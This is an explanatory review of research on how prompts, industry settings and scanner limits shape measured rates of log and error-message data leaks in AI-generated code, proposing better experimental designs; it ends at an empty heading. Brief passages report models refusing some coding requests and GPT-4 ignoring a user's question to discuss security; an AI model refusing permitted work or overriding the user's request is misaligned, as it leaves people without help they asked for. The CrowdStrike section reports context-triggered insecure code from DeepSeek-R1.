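A security prompt may reduce leaks through logs only because the model writes less logging code. In an invented example, a plain prompt produces 100 web handlers. Fifty of them log something, and 10 of those log a password. Another five send exception text to the user, for a total of 15 leaks. With a security prompt, only 20 handlers log anything, and four of those log a password. A study that counts only logging alerts would report a 60% fall, even though 20% of the handlers that log still leak a password, as before. If 15 handlers now send exception text to the user, the total rises to 19 leaks.

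The added error leaks are plausible because models often respond to requests for secure code by handling more errors. After reviewing the C programs, Kharma and colleagues concluded that the CWE-aware prompt had led to more error-handling code, which helps explain why those programs were the longest. The following handlers, written for illustration in Flask, show how this can cause a leak:

```python
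# Without error handling
@app.get("/reports/<int:report_id>")
def get_report(report_id):
    return jsonify(load_report(report_id))

# With error handling
@app.get("/reports/<int:report_id>")
def get_report(report_id):
    try:
        return jsonify(load_report(report_id))
    except Exception as exc:
        return jsonify(error=str(exc)), 500
```

If the database fails in the first version, Flask normally sends the user a generic error page, as long as debugging mode is off. The second version sends the user the exception's text, even though it looks more careful. Similarly, the calculator that Vero and colleagues describe began returning exception text after they added security instructions to the prompt.

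The model may also have moved the data somewhere the scanner doesn't check, for example from an error message to the log. If the prompt forbids sensitive data in logs too, the model can save the request body in a database table for debugging. The scanner's alert disappears in both cases, but the data may still reach someone who shouldn't see it.

Sometimes a scanner finds nothing in a program because the program avoids the task. Kharma and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a program that encrypts a message. With the plain prompt, the program shifted the characters by amounts taken from the key, which isn't secure encryption. With the CWE-aware prompt, it used AES, a real encryption standard, but in an insecure mode in Python, C and C++. A scanner that looks for unsafe settings in calls to encryption libraries can flag the AES version but not the character-shifting version, which makes no such calls.

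Refusals can also skew the measured rate. In the experiment by Khanmohammadi and colleagues, models sometimes declined to write any code, and the number of refusals varied with the model and the prompt. If a model refuses the riskier requests, only the programs it wrote for less risky ones are left to scan.

Testing whether the programs work removes some of these explanations. The table shows which studies reported such tests.

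| Study | Newest model tested | What changed in the prompt | How researchers judged security | Tests of whether the code worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kharma and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | Request for security, steps, named weaknesses | SonarQube, with a review of some findings | None reported |
| Khanmohammadi and colleagues | gpt-oss, August 2025 | Role, warning, scanner findings | OpenGrep | None reported |
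| Wang and colleagues | Kimi K2, July 2025 | Clarity, paraphrase, self-review | Automated comparison with expert checklists | Yes; rates cover working programs only |
| Sternfeld and colleagues | gpt-oss-120B, August 2025 | Small errors | Security tests | Yes; separate tests of function and security |

The functional tests used in some studies might not detect that a prompt had removed useful logging if they check only a function's output. To distinguish a safer log from a missing one, the task would have to require certain entries, such as a record of every failed login, and the tests would have to check that those entries are present and don't contain the password.

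## Does a medical, financial or other setting change the rate?

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a medical or financial setting changes how often generated code leaks data through logs (CWE-532) or error messages (CWE-209), or exposes private information (CWE-359). The closest experiment reworded nine coding tasks for different industries and found little difference in how many programs triggered a scanner alert, but none of the tasks was about leaks.

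### Two opposing hypotheses

The setting could raise or lower the rate. A word such as "patient" may make a model more careful, perhaps because medical software in its training data masks personal details more often. But a program for a clinic handles more sensitive data than one for a warehouse, so the same log call exposes more.

A model can log more carefully in a medical setting and still leak sensitive data more often. In an invented example, a model writes 100 programs that save warehouse records and 100 that save patient records. It logs the whole record in 40 of the warehouse programs and 20 of the patient programs. All 20 of those patient programs leak sensitive data, but none of the warehouse programs do, because warehouse records contain nothing sensitive.

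A hospital deciding whether to use the model needs to know about the 20 leaks, but testing whether the word "patient" makes the model more careful requires comparing programs that handle the same fields.

Mentioning sensitive data in a prompt doesn't guarantee that a model will write careful code. When Pearce and colleagues asked Copilot for a page showing part of a social security number, most of the distinct programs it wrote failed. But the researchers didn't test a neutral version of that page, so the sensitive wording may still have helped.

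### Copilot code by type of software

In *Security Weaknesses of Copilot-Generated Code in GitHub Projects*, Fu, Liang and colleagues (2025) sorted weaknesses by application domain. They searched GitHub for code that developers had credited to Copilot or one of two similar tools, and kept 733 Python and JavaScript files, mostly from 2022 and 2023. They scanned each file with CodeQL and a second scanner (Bandit for Python, ESLint for JavaScript). Two reviewers then removed false alarms and weaknesses in code that the AI tools hadn't written.

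That left 628 weaknesses in 200 files (27.3%). Four were CWE-209 and three were CWE-200, the broad class for exposed information. So at most 4 of the 733 files (0.5%) had a confirmed error-message leak, though the scanners may have missed others.

CWE-532 and CWE-359 don't appear in the results, but the 12 weaknesses assigned to CWE-312 (storing sensitive information in clear text) may include passwords in logs. Fu and colleagues matched each type of alert to a CWE number by hand, and CodeQL's logging rule carries both CWE-312 and CWE-532.

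The six domains are games, web applications, utility tools, AI applications, network communication and "others". These are types of software rather than settings such as health care or banking, so a clinic's booking site and a bank's login page would both count as web applications. Four error-message leaks would also be too few to compare the six domains.

Even with more leaks, the comparison wouldn't isolate the effect of a cue, because the domains differ in other ways:

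- **Task.** Fu and colleagues found that game code was prone to weak random numbers. Games use random numbers constantly, so they offer many chances to make this mistake.
- **Language.** Within web applications, the most common weakness was cross-site scripting in JavaScript but SQL injection in Python. JavaScript often runs in the browser, while Python often handles the database.
- **Author.** More than half of the files (398) came from just 116 projects, so one developer's habits could affect several files in the same domain.

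If hospital software leaked more than games in data like these, the cause could be its login forms, its language or its developers.

### Changing only the words

In *SecDrift*, Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran (2026) avoided most of these differences by writing nine Python tasks, each aimed at one weakness, and rewording them for eight sectors, including health care and banking. Six models from 2024 and 2025 produced code that the researchers could analyse.

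Each task had three versions. The neutral version specified the function's inputs and gave an example of its use. The second was the same but replaced general words with the sector's terms, such as "patient DB" for "database". The third was a realistic request from someone in the sector that described the system and how staff would use the function.

The researchers ran Bandit and Semgrep on the programs and counted any program with at least one alert.

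| Version of the task | Programs with an alert | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 33 of 235 | 14.0% |
| Sector's terminology only | 259 of 1,958 | 13.2% |
| Realistic request from the sector | 223 of 1,959 | 11.4% |

When only the terminology changed, neither sector version differed significantly from the neutral one. If the programs were independent, the 95% interval for the effect would run from a fall of about 5.5 percentage points to a rise of about 4. With the realistic requests, the rate was 11.4% for health care and 11.0% for finance, and neither differed significantly from the neutral rate.

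The realistic requests are a weaker test because they changed more than the setting. They left out the list of inputs and the example, and three of the nine asked for a different operation. When the researchers compared versions of the same task, the realistic requests reduced the odds of an alert, but the reduction came from two tasks. One of these was about reading files safely, and its realistic version used a fixed base folder instead of taking the folder as an input. That change may have made the function safer in any sector.

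The experiment also provides little evidence about leaks. Both scanners ran with all their rules, but they flagged no program solely for a leak. About 80% of the flagged programs (410 of 515) came from a single task, in which models loaded saved data unsafely. A model could have logged far more patient data in the health care versions without noticeably changing the overall rate.

### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1

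*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, reports that context affected vulnerabilities overall, but does not report the effect on leaks separately. CrowdStrike gave 50 fixed coding tasks to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. It varied only the instruction before the task, which told the model that it was a coding assistant. The phrases added to this instruction included "for a healthcare provider", "for a financial institution" and "based in Tibet".

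CrowdStrike tested 121 combinations of phrases, including one with nothing added, and collected 250 answers for each combination, five per task. Another language model scored the answers for vulnerability, with 91% accuracy on 85 answers that a person had also scored.

The share of vulnerable answers was 19% with no added phrase and 27.2% when the instruction mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike found statistically significant changes for several phrases, but it doesn't say whether it adjusted for the number of comparisons. With 120 phrases compared against the same baseline, about six would appear significant at the usual 5% threshold even if none had any effect.

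CrowdStrike doesn't give separate rates for the health care and financial phrases. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 wrote secure payment code when the prompt had no added context, but hard-coded secret values when the code was for "a financial institution based in Tibet". The financial and political cues appeared together, so the example can't isolate the effect of the financial one.

In a follow-up test, CrowdStrike asked DeepSeek-R1 for a web application in a prompt containing several of the politically sensitive terms. The model built one that let anyone open the administrator's page and see users' data. The website it built for a football fan club had less severe flaws. CrowdStrike doesn't report how often either kind of site exposed personal data.

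The choice of model affected the rate more than the Tibet phrase did. Technology Decisions' *CrowdStrike says it found a killswitch in DeepSeek* gives rates of 16%, 43% and 51% for three comparison models with no added phrases.

### When a new name hides the leak

A study of leaks would face a problem that barely affects these two experiments. Scanners often recognise sensitive data by the variable's name, and a change of setting changes the names. Consider two lines written for illustration:

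```python
log.info("saved: %s", password)
log.info("saved: %s", diagnosis)
```

A line that logs a variable named "password" and a line that logs one named "diagnosis" both leak sensitive data if the variables hold what their names suggest. But a rule with a pattern for "password" and none for "diagnosis" will flag only the first line. If a researcher moves a task from a login page to a clinic, the rule can therefore miss a leak it would have caught before.

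CodeQL's results can depend on which name patterns a rule uses and how complete those patterns are. GitHub keeps the patterns for passwords separate from those for private data. For C and C++, GitHub's *Module PrivateData* uses name patterns to identify variables likely to hold private information, and another module covers credentials.

Leaving false alarms aside,

alert rate = leak rate × share of leaks that the scanner detects.

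A study that counts scanner alerts can report that a medical setting makes code safer when it actually makes leaks more common. Suppose a model leaks data in 20% of neutral programs and the scanner detects 90% of those leaks, giving an alert rate of 18%. In a medical setting, the model leaks data in 30% of programs, but the scanner detects only 40% of the leaks because it doesn't cover the medical names, so the alert rate falls to 12%.

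Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran mostly avoided this problem because their most common alerts were for calls such as `pickle.load`, which has the same name in hospital software and banking software. If they repeated the experiment with rules for detecting leaks, the change in terminology between settings could change the count even if the number of leaks stayed the same.

The same variable name can also mean different things. *Programmer's Perception of Sensitive Information in Code* (Ma, Gurjar and colleagues, 2024) found a variable called `mask` both in code that analysed faces and in code that hid IP addresses. A tool that checks only names can't distinguish sensitive biometric data from a measure that protects privacy.

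### People disagree too

Human reviewers can read the surrounding code, but they may not agree on what is sensitive. Ma and colleagues showed 99 people with programming experience 40 Python snippets, each with one variable highlighted. The variables belonged to ten categories of personal information drawn from European and Californian privacy law. Participants rated each variable on a four-level scale from "not sensitive" to "highly sensitive".

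The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than by chance and 1 when they agree completely. Kappa was about 0.11 with four levels and about 0.21 when they reduced the levels to sensitive or not sensitive. People with more security knowledge agreed slightly less than the others. Both groups gave `password` and two payment-related variables some of the highest ratings.

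The results for individual categories need more caution. Kappa for education was slightly below zero because that category had only one variable, `institution`. With a single item, the formula always gives −1/(*n* − 1) for *n* participants, whatever they answer, so the value isn't evidence that they disagreed. Kappa can also be low for a group of similar variables that everyone considers sensitive, because it measures whether people consistently rate some items differently from others.

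The experiment had no health category, so it doesn't show how programmers would judge `diagnosis`. But it suggests that reviewers would agree more readily about a logged password than about an address or an employee profile. If a study used reviewers to compare a login page with a payroll system, some of the difference in leak rates could come from the reviewers' opinions about what is sensitive. Researchers can prevent this by deciding which fields are sensitive before they see any generated code.

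Using a language model to identify sensitive snippets would not have solved the problem either. Ma and colleagues gave 57 of the sensitive snippets to ChatGPT 4.0, which labelled 23 as not sensitive. It missed six of the eight financial snippets but none of the seven about location. Newer models may do better, but uneven errors like these could make leak rates appear to differ between settings when they don't.

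### A design that would separate the effects

A better experiment would use four versions of the same task. Two would give a field a neutral name, such as `notes`, and two would call it `diagnosis`. One version of each pair would say that the program is for a hospital. Everything else, including the number of fields and the logging instructions, would stay the same.

Researchers would run each program with the same distinctive string in the field and search the log and the responses for it. Unlike in a code scan, the variable's name couldn't affect the result. To test error messages, they could give the database a distinctive host name, make the database unavailable and look for that name in the response.

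The table shows invented results for the share of working programs that write the string to the log.

| Name of the field | No setting stated | "For a hospital" |
|---|---|---|
| `notes` | 30% | 24% |
| `diagnosis` | 20% | 12% |

In this example, mentioning a hospital lowers the rate by 6 percentage points when the field has a neutral name and by 8 when it has a sensitive one. The sensitive name lowers it more, by 10 to 12 points. Comparing only the first and last versions would show a fall of 18 points, but not how much of it came from the setting.

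*A.S.E 2.0* (2026) uses a similar comparison to study how the surrounding code in a project affects security. A model rewrites a missing part of a real program, with or without extra code from the project, and the researchers then run functional tests and an attack. They count programs that fail to build or don't work separately from those that work but are vulnerable, and they calculate the effect of the extra code within each task. For leaks, the equivalent would be

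effect on a task = leak rate with the setting − leak rate without it,

averaged over many tasks that involve logging or error handling.

The experiment would also need an unrelated setting, such as a football club, because any extra sentence might change the code. Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran made a similar check with realistic requests from e-commerce and online education. These had an alert rate of 10.5%, close to the 11.4% for the eight main sectors, so the small fall from the neutral rate was probably not specific to those eight.

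This design tests whether the words make the model more careful, but it doesn't measure how much sensitive data real medical programs handle. To measure that, researchers would need a separate set of ordinary tasks from hospitals and other organisations, with the fields their programs normally use. Running a static scanner on the programs from both experiments would also show how many of the observed leaks the scanner misses in each setting.

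## What do scanners miss, and what do they flag wrongly?

A scanner's alert count can be far above or far below the number of real leaks. Researchers measure these errors using precision (the share of a tool's alerts that are correct) and recall (the share of real leaks it finds). None of the evaluations below measured both for a standard scanner's rules on sensitive data in logs (CWE-532) or error messages (CWE-209). The closest figures come from a research tool for Java, which did much better on short test samples than on real software.

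The code examples in this section are invented.

### Data without a telltale name

A rule that matches variable names can miss data with a neutral name:

```python
notes = request.form["notes"]      # the patient's symptoms
log.info("saved: %s", notes)
```

Adding "notes" to the rule's patterns would catch this leak, but the scanner would also flag delivery notes and release notes in other programs.

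The sensitive name can also be missing because the program logs a whole object:

```python
patient = Patient(email=form["email"], diagnosis=form["diagnosis"])
log.info("loaded %s", patient)
```

The output depends on how the programmer defined `Patient`. If it is a dataclass, a type of Python class for storing data, Python writes every field by default, including the diagnosis. For an ordinary class, it writes only the class name and a memory address. To tell the difference, a scanner needs the class definition, which may be in another file, and a rule that uses it. The clinic's handler has a similar problem because it logs the entire request body.

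Configuration data carries the same risk. *SIExVulTS* (Katz, Moshtari and colleagues, 2025) found that part of Apache Pulsar, a messaging system, logged sensitive configuration settings, including passwords.

### Secrets inside exception text

```python
except Exception as exc:
    log.error("save failed: %s", exc)
```

Scanners can miss a patient's symptoms in a logged database error. They would have to trace the symptoms through the database library and into the exception, and they often have no model of what the library includes in its exceptions. A rule that flagged every logged exception would catch this leak, but it would also flag many harmless messages such as "file not found".

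A leak is easier to find if the program writes the message itself. Katz and colleagues describe a method that looks up a patient's medical records and, if it finds none, puts the patient's ID in an exception's message. A scanner can follow the ID into the message because both are in the same method.

### Code outside the scanned file

Many projects have their own logging functions:

```python
from clinic.audit import record
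record("login failed", username, password)
```

A line that passes a password to a function called `record` leaks it if `record` writes its arguments to a log. A pattern rule for `log.info` won't match that line. A scanner that tracks data can follow the password into `record`, but only if it also has the file that defines `record`. Researchers who scan each generated file separately will miss the leak unless they add `record` to the scanner's list of sinks.

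*Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) notes that secrets can leak through error messages, usage reports, response headers and web addresses as well as logs, and that no single type of rule covers all of these channels.

Sometimes the fault is in a setting:

```python
# settings.py
DEBUG = True
```

In Django, a Python web framework, the setting `DEBUG = True` makes the server respond to a failed request with a detailed page that includes the stack trace. A scan of only the request handlers would miss this setting. A scan that included the settings could flag it even if the live server used a different settings file.

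A generated snippet may leave out even more:

```python
def save_user(form):
    logger.info("new user: %s", form)
```

A scanner may miss a leak when it sees only a snippet, because the snippet may not show what `logger` is or what `form` contains. *Can LLM Prompting Serve as a Proxy for Static Analysis* (2024) reports that static analysis of partial code found only 6.3% of command injection flaws and about 1.4% of null pointer errors. These aren't data leaks, but tracing a leak also requires the surrounding code.

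### Harmless lines that trigger alerts

```python
log.info("password changed: %s", password_changed_at)
log.info("token: %s", mask(token))
```

A rule that matches variable names may flag a line that logs `password_changed_at`, although that variable holds only a date. It may also flag a line that logs a token passed through `mask`. That alert is false if `mask` hides the whole value but correct if it hides only the first few characters, so a reviewer has to read the function to find out.

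Katz and colleagues found that false alerts also arise when a program stores sensitive data in a larger object and then exposes a different part of it:

```python
session["password"] = password
log.info("user: %s", session["username"])
```

If the scanner marks the whole `session` object as sensitive, it will flag the log call even though the password never reaches the log.

Other alerts are false only under certain assumptions about who reads the log. *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements* (Sajadi, Dutta and Chatterjee, 2026) reviewed 50 false alerts from CodeQL's Java rule for sensitive data in logs. The most common main reason for judging an alert false, which applied to 15 of them, was that only a restricted group could see the output. A researcher who read CWE-532 literally might count some of those 15 as leaks.

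### Measured precision and recall

SIExVulTS, the tool Katz and colleagues built, looks for exposed information in Java programs in three steps. First, a trained classifier picks out variables and text that seem sensitive, and calls that could expose them. Custom CodeQL queries then look for paths from the data to those calls. Finally, another trained model discards the paths it classifies as harmless.

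Katz and colleagues tested the tool on 300 short Java samples they had created, 161 with a leak and 139 without. It found 11 of the 13 log leaks (CWE-532) and 13 of the 17 error-message leaks (CWE-209), with no false alerts in either class. Because each class had so few leaks, the 95% confidence intervals for recall are wide, about 58% to 96% for log leaks and 53% to 90% for error-message leaks. The test had no category for exposed private information (CWE-359).

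The results were worse on real software. Katz and colleagues labelled 2,555 paths that their CodeQL queries found in 31 open-source projects, and only 22.6% were real exposures. The final filtering step raised precision to 87.2% and kept 93.8% of the real exposures. But the 93.8% doesn't measure how many leaks the whole tool finds, because leaks that CodeQL missed aren't among the 2,555 paths. They also trained the filter on this dataset, so the filter may work less well on other projects.

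The tool found nine of 15 known vulnerabilities in Jenkins, a program for automating software builds. It found all three timing weaknesses and six of the 12 vulnerabilities in the broad class for exposed information (CWE-200). Most of the misses occurred because it didn't recognise the call that exposed the data.

These figures describe a specialised tool, not the standard rules that most studies use. Sajadi and colleagues tested CodeQL's standard Java rules on old versions of 110 projects with known vulnerabilities. The rule for sensitive data in logs missed all three known vulnerabilities of that kind. Because there were only three cases, the rule's real recall could still be above 50%.

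The same rule raised 2,987 other alerts in 90 projects. Sajadi and colleagues classified these alerts as false because they didn't match the known vulnerability, but some could be real leaks that nobody had reported. Their review of 50 alerts can't show how many, because it excluded any that looked like real vulnerabilities.

The most detailed comparison of methods on generated code is Khan's (2026) master's thesis from the University of Turku, *Security Analysis of LLM-Generated Web API Backends*. Khan had GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro write 75 web servers for tasks such as logins and payments. Bandit and Semgrep raised at least one alert for 61 of them (81%). Khan checked the alerts by hand and confirmed 107. All 107 fall into six CWE classes, none of which is CWE-532, CWE-209 or CWE-359.

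Leaks through error messages appeared only when Khan ran the servers. A testing tool sent them valid and invalid requests, and some replied with messages such as "Database connection pool is not available", which Khan labelled CWE-209. Khan used that label for replies with status 502 or 503. The 161 findings include 12 replies with status 503 and none with 502, so at most 12 are leaks of this kind.

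The real number of error leaks could be higher, because Khan counted another 70 findings, all replies with status 500, as crashes. The clinic's leaking handler returns its exception text with status 500, so under Khan's rules it would probably count as a crash instead of a leak.

| Evaluation | What it covered | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katz and colleagues, short samples | CWE-532 | 100% | 85% (11 of 13) |
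| Katz and colleagues, short samples | CWE-209 | 100% | 76% (13 of 17) |
| Katz and colleagues, open-source projects | Exposed information of several kinds | 22.6% before filtering, 87.2% after | Not measured |
| Sajadi and colleagues | CWE-532, standard CodeQL rule | Not measured | 0 of 3 |
| Khan, static scan | All weaknesses | 53% to 74%, depending on the model | Not measured |

### Correcting a leak rate

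In an invented example, a scanner flags 40 of 1,000 programs. A thorough review finds that 30 of the 40 leak data and that the scanner missed another 30 programs that also leak. The scanner's precision is 30/40, or 75%, and its recall is 30/60, or 50%. The true leak rate is 6%, although the scanner flagged 4% of the programs.

A researcher who already knows the precision and recall can calculate the true rate without reviewing every program:

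true rate = flagged share × precision / recall

In the example, this gives 4% × 0.75 / 0.50 = 6%. Multiplying by precision removes the false alarms, which leaves 3%, and dividing by recall adds the leaks the scanner missed.

All three numbers must be in the same unit. The 22.6% that Katz and colleagues measured is a share of data paths. One program can contain many paths, so this figure can't be used to correct a share of programs.

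Low recall also changes the result greatly. If the scanner in the example found only a quarter of the leaks, the same 4% would imply a true rate of 12%. If it found none, as happened when CodeQL's rule was tested on the three known log leaks, the formula would divide by zero and give no estimate.

### Why the correction may not carry over

Precision depends on how common leaks are. Suppose a researcher runs the same scanner on another 1,000 programs, only six of which leak data. The scanner again finds half of the leaks, or three, and flags harmless programs at the same rate as before, producing about 11 false alarms. Its precision is now 3/14, or about 21%. If the researcher corrected the results using the old precision of 75%, the estimated leak rate would be 2.1%, more than three times the true rate of 0.6%.

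Recall can also change, because it depends on how programs leak data. A scanner that finds most leaks when programs log a variable called `password` may find few when they log whole request bodies.

In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) tested how well scanners detect security weaknesses in general. They had three models write Python programs for three benchmarks, then compared alerts from Semgrep and Bandit with a separate security check. For working programs by DeepSeek-V4.1-flash on a benchmark called RiskyPy, the scanners had a precision of 47.6% and a recall of 93.8%. The high recall isn't surprising, because RiskyPy's creators chose tasks that tended to trigger scanner alerts.

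On another benchmark, SecEvalPlus, the same scanners flagged 3.5% of the same model's working programs. Correcting this with the figures from RiskyPy would give

3.5% × 0.476 / 0.938 ≈ 1.8%.

But 62.0% of the programs failed a security test. The scanners' recall on SecEvalPlus was only 4.2%.

The correction for missed and wrongly flagged code can also change with the scanner's version. *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* (2026) reports that CodeQL's recall on C and C++ code was 7% with its 2021 release and 21% with its 2026 release, while precision stayed near 49%. To estimate the true share of flawed code, a researcher would have to multiply the flagged share by about 6.9 for the old release but only 2.4 for the new one.

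The safest approach is to measure precision and recall on the programs being studied. A reviewer can measure precision by checking the flagged programs, of which there are only 40 in the first example, and estimate recall by checking a sample of the other 960. If a random sample of 100 contained three leaks, the 95% interval for missed leaks among all 960 would be about 10 to 81. Adding the 30 confirmed leaks would put the true rate between about 4% and 11%.

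Published recall figures are rare, probably in part because measuring recall takes so much work. *In Specs we Trust?* (2025) describes a manual check of 964 data paths that CodeQL found in add-on packages for Node-RED, a programming tool. The check didn't cover paths that CodeQL had missed, because looking for them would have been extremely labour-intensive and error-prone. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026), a survey of 246 security analysers, found 39 papers that reported recall and 182 that showed a tool could find vulnerabilities but gave no statistic beyond a count.

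### Can a flawed scanner still rank models?

A scanner may correctly show which model leaks more even if its leak rates are wrong. If it misses half of every model's leaks and raises few false alarms, the model with the most flagged programs still leaks the most. Improta and colleagues made a similar argument about false alarms.

The correction formula multiplies each model's flagged share by the scanner's precision divided by its recall, so the ranking is reliable if this ratio is the same for every model. If the ratios differ, the ranking is right only if the gap between the flagged shares is large enough to outweigh the difference.

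The results from Lunghi and colleagues can be used to test whether this holds for weaknesses in general. The percentages in the table are shares of working programs.

| Benchmark and model | Flagged | Insecure | Precision divided by recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 5.9% | 87.3% | 14.9 |
| SecEvalPlus, Qwen2.5-72B | 5.4% | 81.1% | 15.1 |
| SecEvalPlus, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 3.5% | 62.0% | 17.9 |
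| RiskyPy, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 75.5% | 56.6% | 0.75 |
| RiskyPy, Qwen2.5-72B | 76.8% | 58.0% | 0.76 |
| RiskyPy, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 89.6% | 45.5% | 0.51 |

On SecEvalPlus, the scanners missed about 95% of the insecure programs but still ranked the models correctly, because the ratio of flagged to insecure programs was similar across models. On RiskyPy, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash had the lowest share of insecure programs but the highest share of flagged ones, so a study that used only the scanners would have ranked it as the least secure model.

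Neither result is conclusive. The scanners flagged at most 15 programs per model on SecEvalPlus, so the correct order may be partly luck. On RiskyPy, a language model labeled programs as secure or insecure. Two experts who judged 50 of the benchmark's programs agreed on only 33.

Khan's results show a smaller reversal. The published error rates imply that the scanners raised about 85 alerts for DeepSeek V3.2, 40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 37 for GPT-5.2. After the manual check, 63, 21 and 23 remained. Gemini had slightly more alerts than GPT-5.2 before the check and slightly fewer after it. These gaps are too small to rank the two models, but DeepSeek had by far the most alerts both times.

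A scanner can accurately estimate the share of programs that are secure and still misjudge many individual programs. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, 61% of the generated programs were secure according to human-validated labels, and Semgrep classified 60% as secure. But only 65% of Semgrep's reports matched the labels. Its false alarms and misses nearly cancelled out in the total, which might not happen with another model.

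For leaks, the ratio could easily differ between models. One model may tend to log a variable called `password`, which a name-based rule catches, while another may tend to log the whole request, which the rule misses. To check, researchers would have to review a random sample of flagged and unflagged programs from each model. None of the evaluations above included such a review for any leak class.

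### Reading the code

A human reviewer can recognise that `notes` holds symptoms, look up what `record` does and check whether `mask` works. But Ma and colleagues found that reviewers can disagree about what is sensitive. When Katz and colleagues labelled data in Java programs, their agreement (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement) was 0.85 for text strings but only 0.68 for variables.

Manual review also takes a lot of time. Khan audited only 30 of the 75 servers by hand. For each task, Khan chose the three servers with the fewest automated findings and the three with the most. Khan found flaws in 22 of the 30, including some in which the automated tools had found nothing. Because Khan chose extreme cases, the results can't be used to estimate the scanners' recall for all 75.

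### Running the program with marker values

Researchers can also run the program and search its logs and responses for distinctive marker values. A test of the clinic's handler might look like this, where `log_text()` returns everything the server has written to its logs and console:

```python
marker = "mk-" + uuid4().hex
client.post("/symptoms", json={"email": "a@example.org",
            "password": marker, "symptoms": "cough"})
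assert marker not in log_text()
```

The leaking handler fails this test. The result doesn't depend on which function writes the log, so the test can also catch leaks through custom functions such as `record`.

Some data doesn't come from the request, so researchers have to put markers in the database before testing whether one patient can see another's records.

Researchers also need to decide where each marker may appear. For example, a server can properly return a patient's email address to her, but it shouldn't write her password to the log. An exact search would miss a marker that the program shortened or encoded before logging, so researchers should also search for common encodings and recognisable parts of the marker.

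Marker tests find leaks only in code that runs, which is their main weakness. In Khan's access-control task, only an administrator could create users, but the servers started without an administrator. The testing tool therefore couldn't log in, so it didn't test anything that required a login.

The program also has to start, and four of Khan's 75 servers didn't because of faults in their code. Others crashed because their database library rejected the connection address that the test environment supplied. A single function can't run without a program around it, and whoever writes that program decides what data the function receives and where its log goes.

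The table shows how each method would probably handle the examples in this section.

| Example | Static scanner | Reviewer | Marker test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptoms in `notes` | Misses it without a matching name pattern | Finds it if the context shows what `notes` holds | Finds it |
| Whole `patient` object | May miss it | Finds it by checking the class | Finds it |
| Symptoms in a logged exception | Often misses it | Suspects it, but may not know the exact text | Finds it only if the test triggers that error |
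| Password passed to `record` | Misses it without the other file or a custom rule | Finds it with access to the whole project | Finds it if the test collects that log |
| `DEBUG = True` | Finds it only if it scans the settings | Finds it by reading the settings | Finds it only if the test uses the live server's settings |
| Incomplete snippet | Often misses a leak | Has to guess the context | Needs a program around the snippet |
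| Fully masked token | May raise a false alarm | Recognises the mask | Correctly passes it |

Researchers can combine the methods by scanning every program and running marker tests on a random sample. If the tests found 12 leaking programs in a sample of 200, and the scanner had flagged six of them, the scanner's estimated recall for this set of programs would be 50%. That estimate would cover only leaks that the tests can trigger, so the scanner's recall for leaks in rarely used error handlers would remain unknown.

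## Do models recognise and repair these leaks when shown them?

A model that logs a password may be unable to recognise the fault, or it may recognise it only when asked to check. The first problem requires better training, but asking the model to review its code may be enough to fix the second. Researchers counting leaks could also use a model instead of a scanner to judge generated programs, if it recognises leaks reliably.

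The evidence supports both explanations in part. Older models often left security flaws out of their answers until a user asked, but they also struggled when no variable name hinted at sensitive data or when masking was missing or faulty. In the most recent repair test, AI systems fixed an average of 43% of log leaks (CWE-532) in real projects. None of these figures measures how often a model creates a leak.

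### Warnings that nobody asked for

*Do LLMs Consider Security?* (Sajadi, Le and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Llama 3, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo warn users about security flaws they didn't ask about. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. The researchers gave the models 300 questions from Stack Overflow, a programming forum. Each contained Python or JavaScript code that CodeQL had flagged, but the person asking wanted help with something else and didn't mention security.

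In 35 of the questions, the flaw was writing sensitive data to logs (CWE-532). Llama 3 warned of the flaw in 10 of these, Claude 3 in 7 and GPT-4 in 16, an average of 31.4%. In the 55 questions on exposed private information (CWE-359), the models warned of it in 14, 8 and 21 respectively, an average of 26%. These results overlap because CodeQL's logging rule for both languages is tagged with both CWE numbers.

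The average for CWE-532 combines two very different sets of questions:

| Model | Someone on the forum mentioned security; original code | Nobody mentioned security; rewritten code |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 10 of 29 | 0 of 6 |
| Claude 3 | 7 of 29 | 0 of 6 |
| GPT-4 | 15 of 29 | 1 of 6 |

The models had probably seen many of the questions in the first column during training, along with the replies that pointed out the flaw. For the other set, the researchers made the code less familiar by replacing variable names with placeholders, inserting code that does nothing and changing loops.

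Memory of the forum's replies could explain the gap, but so could the new names. Consider two lines written for illustration:

```python
print("connecting as", user, password)
print("connecting as", VAR_0, VAR_1)
```

A person who saw only the line with placeholders couldn't tell that it prints a password either. Flaws that drew no comment on the forum may also have been harder to notice. The experiment can't separate these causes, and six questions are too few for a reliable rate.

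Sajadi and colleagues then chose 50 questions that had drawn no warning from any model, 25 with original code and 25 with rewritten code, and added the words "Address security vulnerabilities". GPT-4 warned about 19 of the questions with original code but only 6 of those with rewritten code. When the researchers instead added CodeQL's description of the flaw, GPT-4 addressed 24 with original code and 20 with rewritten code. So GPT-4 could usually recognise the flaw in original code once asked to address security, but it usually needed a description of the flaw when the code had been rewritten. The 50 questions cover many weaknesses, so they don't give a separate result for leaks.

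Adding the description led GPT-4 to address security and ignore the user's question in 4 of the 50 answers. One user had asked how to prevent duplicate database entries, and GPT-4 discussed only how the code logged and handled credentials.

GPT-4 also did well when researchers asked it directly to find flaws. In *A Methodology for Analysing Coding Bugs for LLMs and SAST* (Tehrani, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025), it identified 30 of 32 flawed code samples, compared with 11 for two scanners combined. But only two of the samples concerned logging. All 32 had a flaw, so the test doesn't measure how often GPT-4 raises false alarms.

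### Naming the fault in logging code

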